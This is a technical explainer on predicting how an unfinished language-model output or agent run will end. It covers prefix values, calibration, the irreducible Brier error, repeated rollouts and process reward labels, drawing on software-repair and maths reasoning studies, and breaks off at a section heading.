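# Predicting the final outcome of an unfinished AI output, and deciding when to halt it

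## What it means to predict the outcome of an unfinished output

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent, a language model that can also run commands and read the results, works through a task one step at a time. Predicting the outcome of an unfinished output means estimating, from the part produced so far, how the finished output will score. People mostly want these estimates so they can act on them, for example by stopping a run that will probably fail or cutting off a harmful answer before a reader sees the rest.

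SWE-bench Verified is a software repair benchmark of 500 bug reports and similar issues from open-source projects. An agent gets the issue and the code, searches, edits, runs tests and submits a patch, which the benchmark scores with its own tests. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.6-27B on these issues with a limit of 100 steps, and it resolved 66.6% of their test set. Suppose one such run has reached step 50. The agent has edited a plausible file, the failing test still fails, and for several steps the agent has been rereading code it had already read. Each further step tends to take more compute than the last, because the model processes a growing history again, and failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. These are reasons to stop, but the agent may be two steps from the fix, in which case stopping would lose a success. Deciding whether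 to stop therefore requires an estimate of the probability that this run, if left alone, will end in a working patch.

### The value of a prefix

Everything the agent produces on one attempt, tool results included, is its *trajectory*, and the part produced so far is a *prefix*. The *outcome*, Y, is the final score of the finished trajectory, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The *policy* is the model, with its sampling settings, that will produce the rest. The *value* of the prefix at step t is the expected outcome if that policy continues:

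V_t = E[Y | prefix at t]

For a 0/1 outcome, this is the probability of success. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) describes it as the fraction of runs that succeed when the task is continued many times from the same prefix under the same conditions. If 1,000 copies of the repair agent continue from step 50 and 600 finish with a working patch, the value is about 0.6, even if the agent reports that it is 95% sure of success. The definition also covers graded scores, for which the value is the expected score.

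The task description is part of the prefix, so a run has a value before its first step. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from Django, a web framework. The same agent with the same model attempted each task ten times. It solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once, so the starting values, V_0, are somewhere near 0.9 and 0.1. A value of 0.3 at step 50 would be a fall from the starting value on the first task and a rise on the second.

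A run can fail because the issue is hard for most models, because this model is weak, or because this particular attempt went wrong (Shi and Assunção, 2026, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*). A retry makes sense only in the last case. A low V_t does not distinguish these cases on its own, but comparing it with V_0 helps decide whether to retry. A fresh attempt by the same model has value V_0, so restarting gains something when V_t has fallen well below V_0 and gains little when V_0 was low all along.

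### One prefix, several values

The value of a prefix is defined only once we specify which policy will continue it, how much more that policy can write, and what counts as success. Nikulkov (2026) writes in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that the expected final reward is "not intrinsic prefix quality", because it averages over what the continuing policy will write.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested what happens when a different model takes over a run. The experiment forked live SWE-bench runs 30% and 70% of the way through, rebuilt the working environment, and let either the original model or another one continue. The models were Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-14B. Switching models changed the final result five times. The larger model succeeded in runs that the smaller one had been failing, and the smaller one failed on the only issue that the larger had solved.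 The result never changed in the 359 forks where the same model continued. These results point in the direction the definition would suggest, but the evidence is thin, since the models solved at most 3% of the issues in their ordinary runs and the five changes involve only three issues.

The outcome also depends on the earlier work, even when the same model continues it. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) compares models continuing their own work with models continuing another model's. On formal reasoning, a weaker model generally did better continuing a stronger model's work than its own, and a stronger model tended to do worse continuing a weaker one's. There were exceptions, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which did better in physics when continuing work from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B than when continuing its own.

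We could instead predict the outcome of the best possible continuation. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this *optimal value* from the expected outcome under a given model, and the two can differ greatly. For a 0/1 outcome, the optimal value is 1 whenever any successful continuation exists. Our repair agent could in principle undo its edits and write the right patch, so its optimal value at step 50 is almost certainly 1, which doesn't help us decide whether to let it continue.

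The token budget has a similarly large effect. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut a model's mathematical reasoning at various points and sampled continuations of up to 1,024 reasoning tokens. Ministral-3 3B, a small reasoning model, seemed to have breakthroughs partway through, after which most continuations succeeded. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from only the first 16 tokens of its reasoning. The apparent breakthrough was the point at which the remaining work began to fit the budget. With no partial reasoning to continue from, Ministral-3 solved 0% of 42 problems with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. Gemma-4 E4B, on 40 problems, stayed at 10–12% throughout. So a low value can mean that the model needs more tokens or that it cannot solve the problem, and only changing the budget can show which.

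The effect of the step budget also depends on the policy. In one of Gonuguntla's comparisons, the larger model used up its 50 steps without submitting in 24 of 30 runs, compared with 17 of 30 for the smaller one. This single comparison may not generalise, but it is a reason not to assume that the stronger model always gives the higher value when few steps remain.

The prediction also depends on which outcome is chosen. A patch can pass the benchmark's tests and still be one that the project would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents from mid-2024 to mid- or late 2025, and found that maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed. If that proportion held for the run at step 50, a value of 0.6 for "passes the tests" would be about 0.3 for "gets merged". Cognition's *Introducing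 FrontierCode* presents a benchmark that directly scores whether a patch would be merged, with style and test quality among its criteria. The outcome can also be safety. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses the same formula with Y = 1 when the finished response is safe. A prefix that is very likely to end in a complete, working answer may be very unlikely to end in a safe one.

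### How the value moves

As the run goes on, its value rises and falls, but under a fixed policy it does not drift in a predictable direction. The value now equals the average of the values one step later:

V_t = E[V_{t+1} | prefix at t]

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. For example, the repair agent at step 50, with a value of 0.6, might be equally likely to take either of two actions next. If it traces the bad data back to its source, the value rises to 0.9. If it patches the line that raised the error, the value falls to 0.3. The average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, which equals the current value. The same holds one step after the patch. With probability ¼ the agent notices that it has only hidden the symptom, and the value rises to 0.75; otherwise it builds on the bad patch, and the value falls to 0.15. The average is ¼ × 0.75 + ¾ × 0.15 = 0.3.

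The value at step 50 already includes every possible continuation, good or bad, weighted by how often the policy produces it. If the value were sure to be higher at step 51, the extra successes would already be included at step 50. Individual moves can still change the value, and those changes add up to the difference between the starting value and the final outcome. For example, a run whose value goes from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.75 and then succeeds has changes of −0.3, +0.45 and +0.25, which sum to 0.4, the difference between 0.6 and 1.

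This property gives a simple check on any estimator. Over a large set of runs, the true values must average to the same success rate at every step. If an estimator averages 0.8 at step 10 and 0.6 at step 50 on the same runs, it is wrong at one or both steps. Finished runs must stay in the average with their final scores. Successful runs tend to end sooner, so dropping finished runs would lower the average even when every estimate is right. The property also holds only while the policy stays the same. Changing the model at step 50 can raise or lower the true values, because the earlier values are averages over how the original model would continue.

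### Correct steps and good positions

In measured traces, a fall in value does not always mark a mistake, and a rise does not always mark a good step. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimated the value after each token of a solution by sampling 64 continuations and counting how many reached the right answer. In one solution by Qwen3-4B to a competition problem, the estimated value fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither token was the solution's arithmetic error. The value then recovered to 0.80 once the model had written "But wait" and begun to correct itself, and the final answer was right. Of the 358 solutions with at least one such sharp drop, 32.4% still ended correctly. Sometimes the drop and the mistake do coincide. In a solution by Llama-3.1-8B, the value collapsed at the token where the model factored 1,092 incorrectly, writing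 a second 7 instead of a 3.

A step can also be correct even though the run will fail. For example, the repair agent might open the module that contains the bug with only three steps left. Opening it is the right choice, but three steps are too few to read the module, fix it and submit.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether a step is correct from its value, which is a forecast of whether a particular model will reach the right answer from there. Human reviewers checked solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that reached the right answer, and found faulty steps in 5.1% of those on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and 43.4% of those on the much harder Omni-MATH. On hard problems, a right answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps were right. Process reward models score each step of an unfinished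 solution, but papers differ on what the score means. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it as step correctness and notes that some other work defines it as an estimate of eventual success. A score of 0.8 can mean either that the step is probably right or that the solution will probably succeed.

Process reward models that estimate value help a search decide which partial solutions to extend. Reinforcement learning uses a critic, a value estimator trained alongside the policy, to determine which parts of an answer contributed to the final reward; *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) does this for individual tokens. Other systems use the estimate to end runs early. Wang and colleagues halt repair agents that look likely to fail. *EarlyEval* (2026) cuts the cost of benchmarking agents by predicting success or failure from partial runs, and lets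 a run continue when neither prediction is confident. Safety monitors check a response as the model writes it and can intervene before it is complete.

### How wrong an estimate can be

Each of these systems has only an estimate of V_t, which can be wrong in two ways. *Bias* is the gap between the average estimate and the true value. If the true value is 0.6 and the estimates average 0.75, the bias is +0.15. *Variance* measures how much the estimates scatter around their own average. If we sample eight continuations from a prefix whose value is 0.6, we could easily get anywhere from three to seven successes, which give estimates from 0.375 to 0.875. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 / 8 = 0.03, which gives a typical error of about 0.17. With 64 continuations the typical error falls to about 0.06, but more sampling does not reduce bias.

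Each run usually gives only one outcome and no true probability to compare an estimate with, so people judge estimators over many runs. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If 100 prefixes each get an estimate of 0.8 and 60 of the runs succeed, the estimates are 0.2 too high. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, most of all with weaker models and harder problems. One likely reason is that the scorer is given the text of the solution but not told which model will finish it.

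*AUROC* measures how well risk scores rank failed runs above successful ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0/1 outcome, and lower is better. A predicted success probability of 0.8 contributes 0.04 to that mean if the run succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

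The twenty Django runs show how differently the same predictor can score on these measures. The table gives scores for three predictors that use no information from the run and assign the same probability of success to every attempt at a task. The calibration gap is the average distance between the predicted probability and the observed success rate.

| Estimate for django-10914 / django-10973 | Calibration gap | AUROC, all 20 runs | AUROC within each task | Brier score |
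|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.215 |

The constant guess of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since ten of the twenty runs succeeded, but it is useless for choosing between runs. Park and colleagues warn about this weakness in calibration measures. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as Raghu and colleagues stress in arguing for scores that cover the whole sequence of estimates. The last two predictors therefore have the same AUROC of 0.90, although one of them assigns a 60% chance to a task that the agent solves one time in ten. AUROC may be good enough for picking the best of several candidates, but it is not good enough for a rule such as "stop below 0.2".

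The Brier score separates all three, but even a perfect estimator usually can't bring it to zero. If the agent's chances are 0.9 and 0.1 and the runs contain no further clue, the best expected score is 0.09. The 0.50 within each task matters more for the agent at step 50. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use these same two tasks to show that a predictor can reach 0.90 overall by identifying the harder task, even if it can't identify which attempts at that task will fail. To do better, it needs something in the first fifty steps that distinguishes this run from the other attempts.

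## How much of the final outcome an unfinished output reveals

The outcome of a run can remain uncertain even when the exact value of its prefix is known. If the repair agent at step 50 has a value of 0.6, four in ten continuations fail, and nothing in the first fifty steps can show whether this run will be one of them. Every estimator therefore has the same minimum expected error, which depends on the prefix and the policy.

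### The error that no estimator can remove

Let V be the true value of a prefix and f an estimator's prediction from that prefix. The prediction error has two parts:

Y − f = (Y − V) + (V − f)

Squaring this gives (Y − V)², (V − f)² and a cross term, 2(Y − V)(V − f). For any given prefix, V and f are fixed numbers, and Y − V averages zero because V is the average of Y. The cross term therefore averages zero too. For a 0/1 outcome, (Y − V)² equals (1 − V)² with probability V and V² with probability 1 − V, which averages to V(1 − V). Averaging over all the prefixes at a checkpoint gives

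E[(Y − f)²] = E[V(1 − V)] + E[(V − f)²]

The left side is the expected Brier score. The first term on the right is the randomness still to come, and the second is the estimator's error. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026), a statistics paper, derives the same identity and calls the first term "irreducible uncertainty" because it is the same for every prediction rule.

With true chances of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two Django tasks, the first term is 0.09 before an attempt begins. The predictor that assigned 0.9 and 0.6 scored 0.215. The extra 0.125 is the average of its squared errors, which were 0 on the first task and 0.25 on the second, where its prediction was 0.5 too high.

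The first term is often much larger than the second. At V = 0.6 the first term is 0.24, and an estimate of 0.75 adds only 0.0225. A badly biased estimator can therefore have nearly the same Brier score as a perfect one. A score of 0.24 might come from a perfect estimator on runs that are hard to predict or from a poor estimator on easy ones.

A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, faces the same limit. The model computes those activations from the prefix, so they contain no extra information about its future random choices. They may still make V much easier to work out. An estimator that reads only the last few steps can do worse than the limit, because whatever it misses in the earlier steps adds to the second term.

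### How the limit falls during a run

Because the value is a martingale under a fixed policy, its next change averages zero, and the average of V_{t+1}² exceeds V_t² by exactly the average squared change. Substituting this into V(1 − V) gives

E[V_{t+1}(1 − V_{t+1})] = E[V_t(1 − V_t)] − E[(V_{t+1} − V_t)²]

So the minimum error never rises on average, and it falls only when the value moves. At the end of the run the value equals the outcome, 0 or 1, and no uncertainty remains. Adding up all the steps gives

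E[sum of all squared changes in V] = E[V_0(1 − V_0)]

Suppose a run starts at 0.5, moves to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and then finishes.

| Point in the run | Value | Minimum expected error | Average squared change since the previous point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.25 | – |
| Midway | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| End | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

The changes add up to 0.25, the initial uncertainty. A perfect monitor at the midpoint would have removed 36% of that uncertainty. The other 64% depends on output the model has not yet generated.

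These results hold on average, but individual runs can differ. If a run's value goes from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.75 and the run then succeeds, the squared changes are 0.09, 0.2025 and 0.0625. They add up to 0.355, which is more than the initial uncertainty of 0.24. A run can also become harder to predict as it continues. If its value falls from 0.9 to 0.5, V(1 − V) rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that the identity can also test anyone's changing beliefs. They compare "movement", the sum of squared changes in a stated probability p, with the fall in p(1 − p) over the same period. The two are equal on average for correct beliefs, so the test doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. Forecasts of geopolitical events by over three thousand people showed 20% too much movement. An algorithm that predicts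 baseball games play by play showed slightly too little. Prices on a large betting market were close to equality once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

The same test works on a monitor's estimates, but a monitor can pass it without being useful. For example, a monitor that reports the correct V_0 until the result arrives has exactly the right amount of expected movement, even though its estimates use no information from the unfinished output.

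Noise in the estimates also adds to the measured movement. Suppose the true value stays at 0.5 and we estimate it at every step from eight fresh rollouts. Each estimate has variance 0.03125, so the expected squared difference between neighbouring estimates is 0.0625. After four steps the expected total is 0.25, the same as for a whole run that starts at 0.5.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled continuations from points along the reasoning of two 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions. The distribution of final answers seemed to jump constantly when they used few samples, but with hundreds it was mostly flat or drifting slowly, with sharp changes at a few "forking points". The noise shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected from chance alone. In these fairly short answers, much of the information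 about the outcome came in a few places.

### What the task decides and what the run adds

Some of the variation in outcomes exists before any run starts, because tasks differ in difficulty. The variance of the outcome across all tasks and runs splits accordingly:

Var(Y) = Var(V_0) + E[V_0(1 − V_0)]

The first part is the variance between tasks, and the second is the variance between attempts at the same task. For the two Django tasks, the total variance is 0.25, with 0.16 between tasks and 0.09 within them. The share between tasks, here 64%, is an intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes using this measure to show how inconsistent agents are from one trial to the next.

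At a checkpoint partway through, the within-task part splits again:

Var(Y) = Var(V_0) + E[(V_t − V_0)²] + E[V_t(1 − V_t)]

The middle term measures how much the run has revealed so far about the outcome. It is the most that reading the run can lower the Brier score of a predictor that already uses V_0.

The within-task share of the outcome variance depends on the model and the benchmark. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a beta distribution, which can be bell- or U-shaped, fits success rates on individual questions quite well. In the simplest version, a model with average accuracy p has question-level success rates that follow Beta(p, 1 − p), which has variance p(1 − p)/2. The total outcome variance is p(1 − p), so half of it lies between questions and half within them. More accurate models tended to have question-level success rates closer to 0 or 1, which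 puts a larger share of the variance between questions.

The balance also depends on temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, variation between questions dominated at temperature 0.2 and variation between samples dominated at 0.8. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most likely next token. The question then fixes the whole answer, apart from small numerical differences in computation, so V_0 is already 0 or 1 and the run doesn't change it. A probe may predict such outcomes well from the first few tokens, but they were determined before the run began. Agents keep some randomness even at temperature zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that overall scores at this setting still varied between repetitions,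 with standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points.

### Measuring the limit with repeated rollouts

Nobody observes V directly, but repeated rollouts from the same prefix can estimate V(1 − V). If a fraction p̂ of K rollouts succeed, the obvious estimate is p̂(1 − p̂). It is too low on average, because p̂ itself scatters around V with variance V(1 − V)/K:

E[p̂(1 − p̂)] = V(1 − V) × (K − 1)/K

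Multiplying by K/(K − 1) removes the bias. With two rollouts, the corrected estimate is 0.5 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. These are poor estimates for any one prefix, since the true value cannot exceed 0.25, but their average over many prefixes converges to the true average.

Suppose we take 1,000 repair runs at step 50, continue each one twice, and find that the two outcomes differ for 30% of them. The minimum expected Brier score at that checkpoint is then about 0.15. If a monitor scores 0.21 on the same prefixes, its own error accounts for 0.06, so it typically misses the true probability by about 0.24. Without these continuations, we could not tell how much of the 0.21 a better monitor might remove.

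Leaving out the correction biases every estimate by the same proportion, so adding more prefixes does not remove the bias. The variance missing within tasks is also wrongly counted as variance between them. Wang tested this on a set of maths problems, using five samples per question to estimate how much the gap between two models varied from question to question. Without the correction, the typical error was 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. The rollouts must also use the original policy and budget, and the compute they need grows quickly with the number of prefixes.

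### What partial work is worth compared with a fresh start

A high value after 3,000 tokens could mean that those tokens contain an insight the model would rarely find again, or that they contain work it could easily repeat. Bulut separated these cases by comparing continuations with fresh attempts on 89 competition problems, using Ministral-3 and Gemma-4, for a total of 178 problem-model pairs.

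The cuts fell between 16 and 8,192 tokens into one long attempt per pair, and the model wrote four continuations from each cut. The continuations are compared with fresh attempts of up to 8,192 tokens, with the prefix counted toward the total length. For example, a 3,072-token prefix plus a 1,024-token continuation is compared with a fresh attempt of 4,096 tokens.

Bulut counted a prefix as having value that fresh computation could not provide if it met three conditions. Continuations had to succeed at least 75% of the time, both from that prefix and from the next cut. They also had to beat the matched restart by at least 50 percentage points, and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens had to succeed less than 75% of the time. Only one of the 178 pairs qualified, at 896 tokens into the attempt. Two more met the 50-point margin, but a 4,096-token restart solved them. Bulut collected 98 of the pairs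 after setting the rules, and none of those qualified.

This suggests that sudden, irreplaceable breakthroughs are rare in these models, though 1 in 178 somewhat overstates how rare. That is because Bulut classed 84 pairs as unsolved and 43 as solved within the first 16 tokens, leaving only 51 where a breakthrough could have appeared partway through. Loosening the margin to 25 points raised the number of prefixes that cleared it from three to seven.

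The partial work was still useful. In 13 of Ministral-3's attempts, continuations became reliable only at the last cut. For nine of these, Bulut had a restart with an exactly comparable budget, and continuing succeeded more often than restarting in all nine, by a median of 31 percentage points. For the other four, the nearest restart had 1,024 tokens too few, and continuing did better in two and tied in two. These comparisons favour continuing because Bulut chose the cases for their high success rates after the cut. An 8,192-token restart also reached a 75% success rate in 11 of the 13 cases, so the prefix mostly saved tokens rather than making otherwise unreachable solutions possible.

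The experiment also indicates how much the outcome still depends on chance partway through. Bulut took 148 prefixes where one, two or three of the four continuations had succeeded, and ran four more from each. Of these prefixes, 38 had at least six successes in eight continuations, 55 had at most two, and the other 55 had three to five. Some of that middle group is there only because Bulut selected prefixes with mixed results. The second four continuations played no part in the selection, so they avoid this bias, and 58% of the prefixes gave mixed results on them too.

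Applying the K/(K − 1) correction to the second four attempts gives an average V(1 − V) of about 0.16. The overall success rate in those attempts was 43%, so a constant guess of 0.43 would have a Brier score of about 0.25. Knowing the exact value of every prefix would lower that score to about 0.16, a reduction of only about a third. The remaining error would be smaller across all prefixes, since these are the ambiguous ones, but ambiguous cases are where better predictions would help a monitor most.

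### Whether the first tokens give the outcome away

Several papers report that a model's success can be predicted almost as soon as it starts. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained a linear probe on the hidden states of the first four reasoning tokens and got an AUROC of 0.84. The data came from one attempt, limited to 512 tokens, at each of 1,500 competition problems, half easy and half hard. David interprets the result as an early "internal self-assessment".

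Differences in problem difficulty could account for much of this figure. One of David's models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, a predictor that uses only the easy or hard label would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe still reached 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, but difficulty varies within each group too. The token limit probably also contributes, since 566 attempts reached it before the reasoning finished, and an attempt can fail by running out of tokens. Most importantly, David used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the question fixed each outcome in advance. The experiment therefore cannot show how attempts at the same question differ.

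Bulut reconstructed this result on a different model, using public data with 256 sampled attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 problems. Across problems, a probe of the same kind reached an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, close to David's 0.84. Bulut then tested it within the 22 problems that had a good mix of successes and failures, where differences in difficulty between problems cannot help the probe. The AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527, and it stayed indistinguishable from guessing at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens.

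Bulut's results match David's well only at the start. David's AUROC stayed around 0.8 past 100 tokens, while in Bulut's reconstruction the AUROC across problems fell to 0.586 by token 16 and to about 0.55 soon after. Bulut's explanation is that the earliest hidden states still carry information about the question, which fades as the model writes. This does not explain why the AUROC stayed high in David's data, which could be due to the different model, the greedy decoding or the token limit.

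In a larger dataset, problem difficulty alone predicted much of the outcome. For 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted each outcome from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, usually just one. This predictor uses neither the text of the question nor that of the answer, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the range that papers on hidden-state probes report. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this result. Its probes predicted success with 60% to 76.4% accuracy before the model had written any token, on data where guessing gives 50%. With Llama-3.1-8B on olympiad problems, accuracy was 76.4% before the answer began and 75.9% once it was complete. Before the first token, a probe can only estimate V_0, and these attempts also ran at temperature zero.

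Bulut also tested whether early signals add anything to a good estimate of difficulty, and fixed the analysis before looking at the test results. The baseline used the problem's difficulty rating, its topic, simple text statistics and which model was answering. Bulut then added 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens, such as the model's uncertainty about each next token and how its hidden states changed. The AUROC for eventual success rose from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with a 95% interval from −0.054 to +0.167. This null result is weak because the test set had only 33 attempts and the baseline was already perfect on Gemma-4's 16. The test cannot rule out a gain of 0.1, which would be useful in practice.

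Some attempts differ early in ways a probe can detect. In a follow-up check on the 22 problems, Bulut found clear signals after four tokens in three problems, each of which had few failed attempts. In two of the three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model answered without reasoning first.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a similar pattern on synthetic logic questions. Kirin's probe read the first 48 tokens of attempts that had not yet stated an answer. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same question, it scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%. The signal was concentrated in pairs where the incorrect attempt reached its answer sooner, which suggests that the probe was detecting attempts that would answer early.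 A simple classifier using only the words in those 48 tokens did equally well. The figure was 53% on school maths problems, which is compatible with guessing, and an inconclusive 57% for a related model on the logic task. The opening of an attempt can therefore reveal something about that attempt, but so far the evidence is mainly for one kind of failure on a few kinds of problem.

Signals of the final outcome also seem to appear late in agent runs. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that no uncertainty measure it tested had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run.

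A low score like this, or Bulut's 0.496, could mean that attempts at the same task still have nearly equal chances of success at that point, or that their chances already differ in a way the predictor misses. To distinguish these explanations, one could take several partial attempts at the same task, continue each many times, and check whether their success rates differ by more than sampling noise. Bulut's 256 attempts per problem each ran only once from start to finish, so they show what a linear probe could recover from the first tokens, but not how much those tokens reveal about the outcome.

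## Estimating value by sampling continuations

The most direct way to estimate the value of a prefix is to have the policy finish it K times and average the outcomes. For text, this only requires giving the model the same tokens each time. For the repair agent at step 50, it also requires restoring the files and running processes, so that every continuation starts from the same state. If three of eight continuations end in a working patch, the estimate is 0.375.

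This estimate is unbiased if the copies use the same policy and budget as the original run. *On Time, Within Budget* (2026) uses it to plan agent workflows. For each possible next action, the planner simulates the rest of the workflow N times under each of several continuation policies and counts how often the work finishes within the remaining budget and deadline. It then takes the action with the highest estimated success rate. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest of several is too high on average, because the planner tends to pick estimates that are high by chance. If two actions both have a true success rate of 0.5 and each is simulated eight times, the higher estimate averages about 0.60. Estimating the chosen action's success rate again from new simulations would remove this bias.

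### Precision and cost

The average of K independent rollouts has variance V(1 − V)/K. For V = 0.3 and K = 8, the standard error is √(0.21/8), or about 0.16. A 95% margin is roughly twice that, so eight rollouts can't reliably distinguish a poor prefix from a fairly good one. Eight failures in a row happen about 6% of the time when V = 0.3. To get a 95% margin of 0.05, we need roughly 320 rollouts (1.96² × 0.21/0.05²).

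Measuring how much one step changed the value takes more sampling, because the errors of two estimates combine. If the value falls from 0.5 to 0.4, we need about 200 rollouts on each side of the step to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.05.

Sampling eight rollouts after each step of a 20-step solution, with 100 tokens per step, takes 152,000 tokens, 76 times the length of the original solution. A rollout from the end of step 1 has 19 steps left to write, one from the end of step 2 has 18, and so on, so one rollout from every prefix adds up to 190 steps. With 320 rollouts per prefix, the total is about 6 million tokens. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. These figures assume that continuations are about as long as the rest of the original, and they don't include processing the prefix or running an agent's tools.

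A live monitor must also score every rollout, usually without an answer key or hidden test suite. Rollouts are therefore better suited to offline work, such as labelling training data or checking an estimator that uses less compute.

Giving more rollouts to prefixes whose outcomes vary more can save compute. *How to Allocate, How to Learn* (2026) derives a rule for reinforcement learning that allocates rollouts to each prompt in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes. Applied to two prefixes with values of 0.5 and 0.9, the rule would split 80 rollouts 50 to 30. This lowers the total variance of the two estimates by only about 6% compared with an even split. The rule also requires an initial estimate of V. A prefix that fails in all of its first eight rollouts has an estimated variance of zero and would get no more rollouts, even though its value could well be 0.3. *$V_{0.5}$*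 (2026) instead starts with a trained model's prediction for the prompt, adds a few rollouts, and samples more only if their results differ from the prediction.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) labels steps without sampling continuations. It measures how much a step raises the model's probability of the right answer compared with plausible wrong answers. On 10,000 samples, this took 2% of the tokens and 16% of the time needed to label with eight rollouts. Reward models trained on the two sets of labels were about equally good at separating correct steps from incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.759. However, the score is not a probability of success, and computing it requires the right answer.

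### Soft and hard labels

Process reward models often learn from rollouts, and there are two common ways to turn K outcomes into a label. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, define the *soft label* as the fraction of rollouts that succeed and the *hard label* as 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. The soft label averages V. The hard label is 0 only if all K rollouts fail, which has probability (1 − V)^K, so its average is

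E[hard label] = 1 − (1 − V)^K

| True value | Average soft label | Average hard label, K = 8 | Average hard label, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.94 | above 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

More rollouts make the soft label more precise but move the hard label further from V. With enough rollouts, the hard label is 1 for any prefix from which the policy can succeed at all. This can be reasonable for labeling correct steps, since a correct step on a hard problem may still have a low value. But the hard label is a poor guide to whether to halt a run, because prefixes with values of 0.3 and 0.9 almost always get the same label.

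With K = 8, a model that learned these labels perfectly would output 0.94 for a prefix with a value of 0.3. Since K is known, we could convert the output back with V = 1 − (1 − output)^(1/K), but small errors in outputs near 1 become large errors in V. For example, outputs of 0.94 and 0.99 correspond to values of about 0.30 and 0.44.

### Errors that more sampling does not remove

The variance formula assumes that the rollouts come from the policy whose value we want to estimate. If another model, the *completer*, writes them, the average converges to the completer's success rate. Suppose our repair agent has a value of 0.6 at step 50, but a smaller, cheaper model would succeed from there only 20% of the time. A thousand rollouts by the smaller model would give a precise estimate of about 0.2.

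In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the errors completers make in locating mistakes. They used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people marked the first mistake. Four completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters wrote eight rollouts from each step, and the first step from which none succeeded counted as the predicted mistake. Some predictions came too early because the completer failed from a correct prefix, mostly on questions it rarely solved from scratch. Others came too late because the completer corrected the mistake. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the late predictions were mostly on questions it usually solved. A stronger completer is therefore not always better for finding mistakes, and Ding and colleagues recommend matching its ability to the difficulty of the problem.

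When the completer corrects a mistake, the label is wrong about the step, but the estimate of V is too high only if the completer recovers more often than the original model would. The noise figures below measure disagreement with human judgements of steps, not error in V.

A wrong answer key also biases the estimate. If the key lists 12 but the correct answer is 14, rollouts measure the chance of writing 12, so a model that nearly always solves the problem gets a value near zero. Ding and colleagues found that adding some synthetic maths problems to their training data made the results much worse. They suspected that many of these problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers.

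Finally, scoring rollouts only on the final answer misses faulty reasoning that happens to reach it, however many rollouts there are.

### Measuring and reducing the noise

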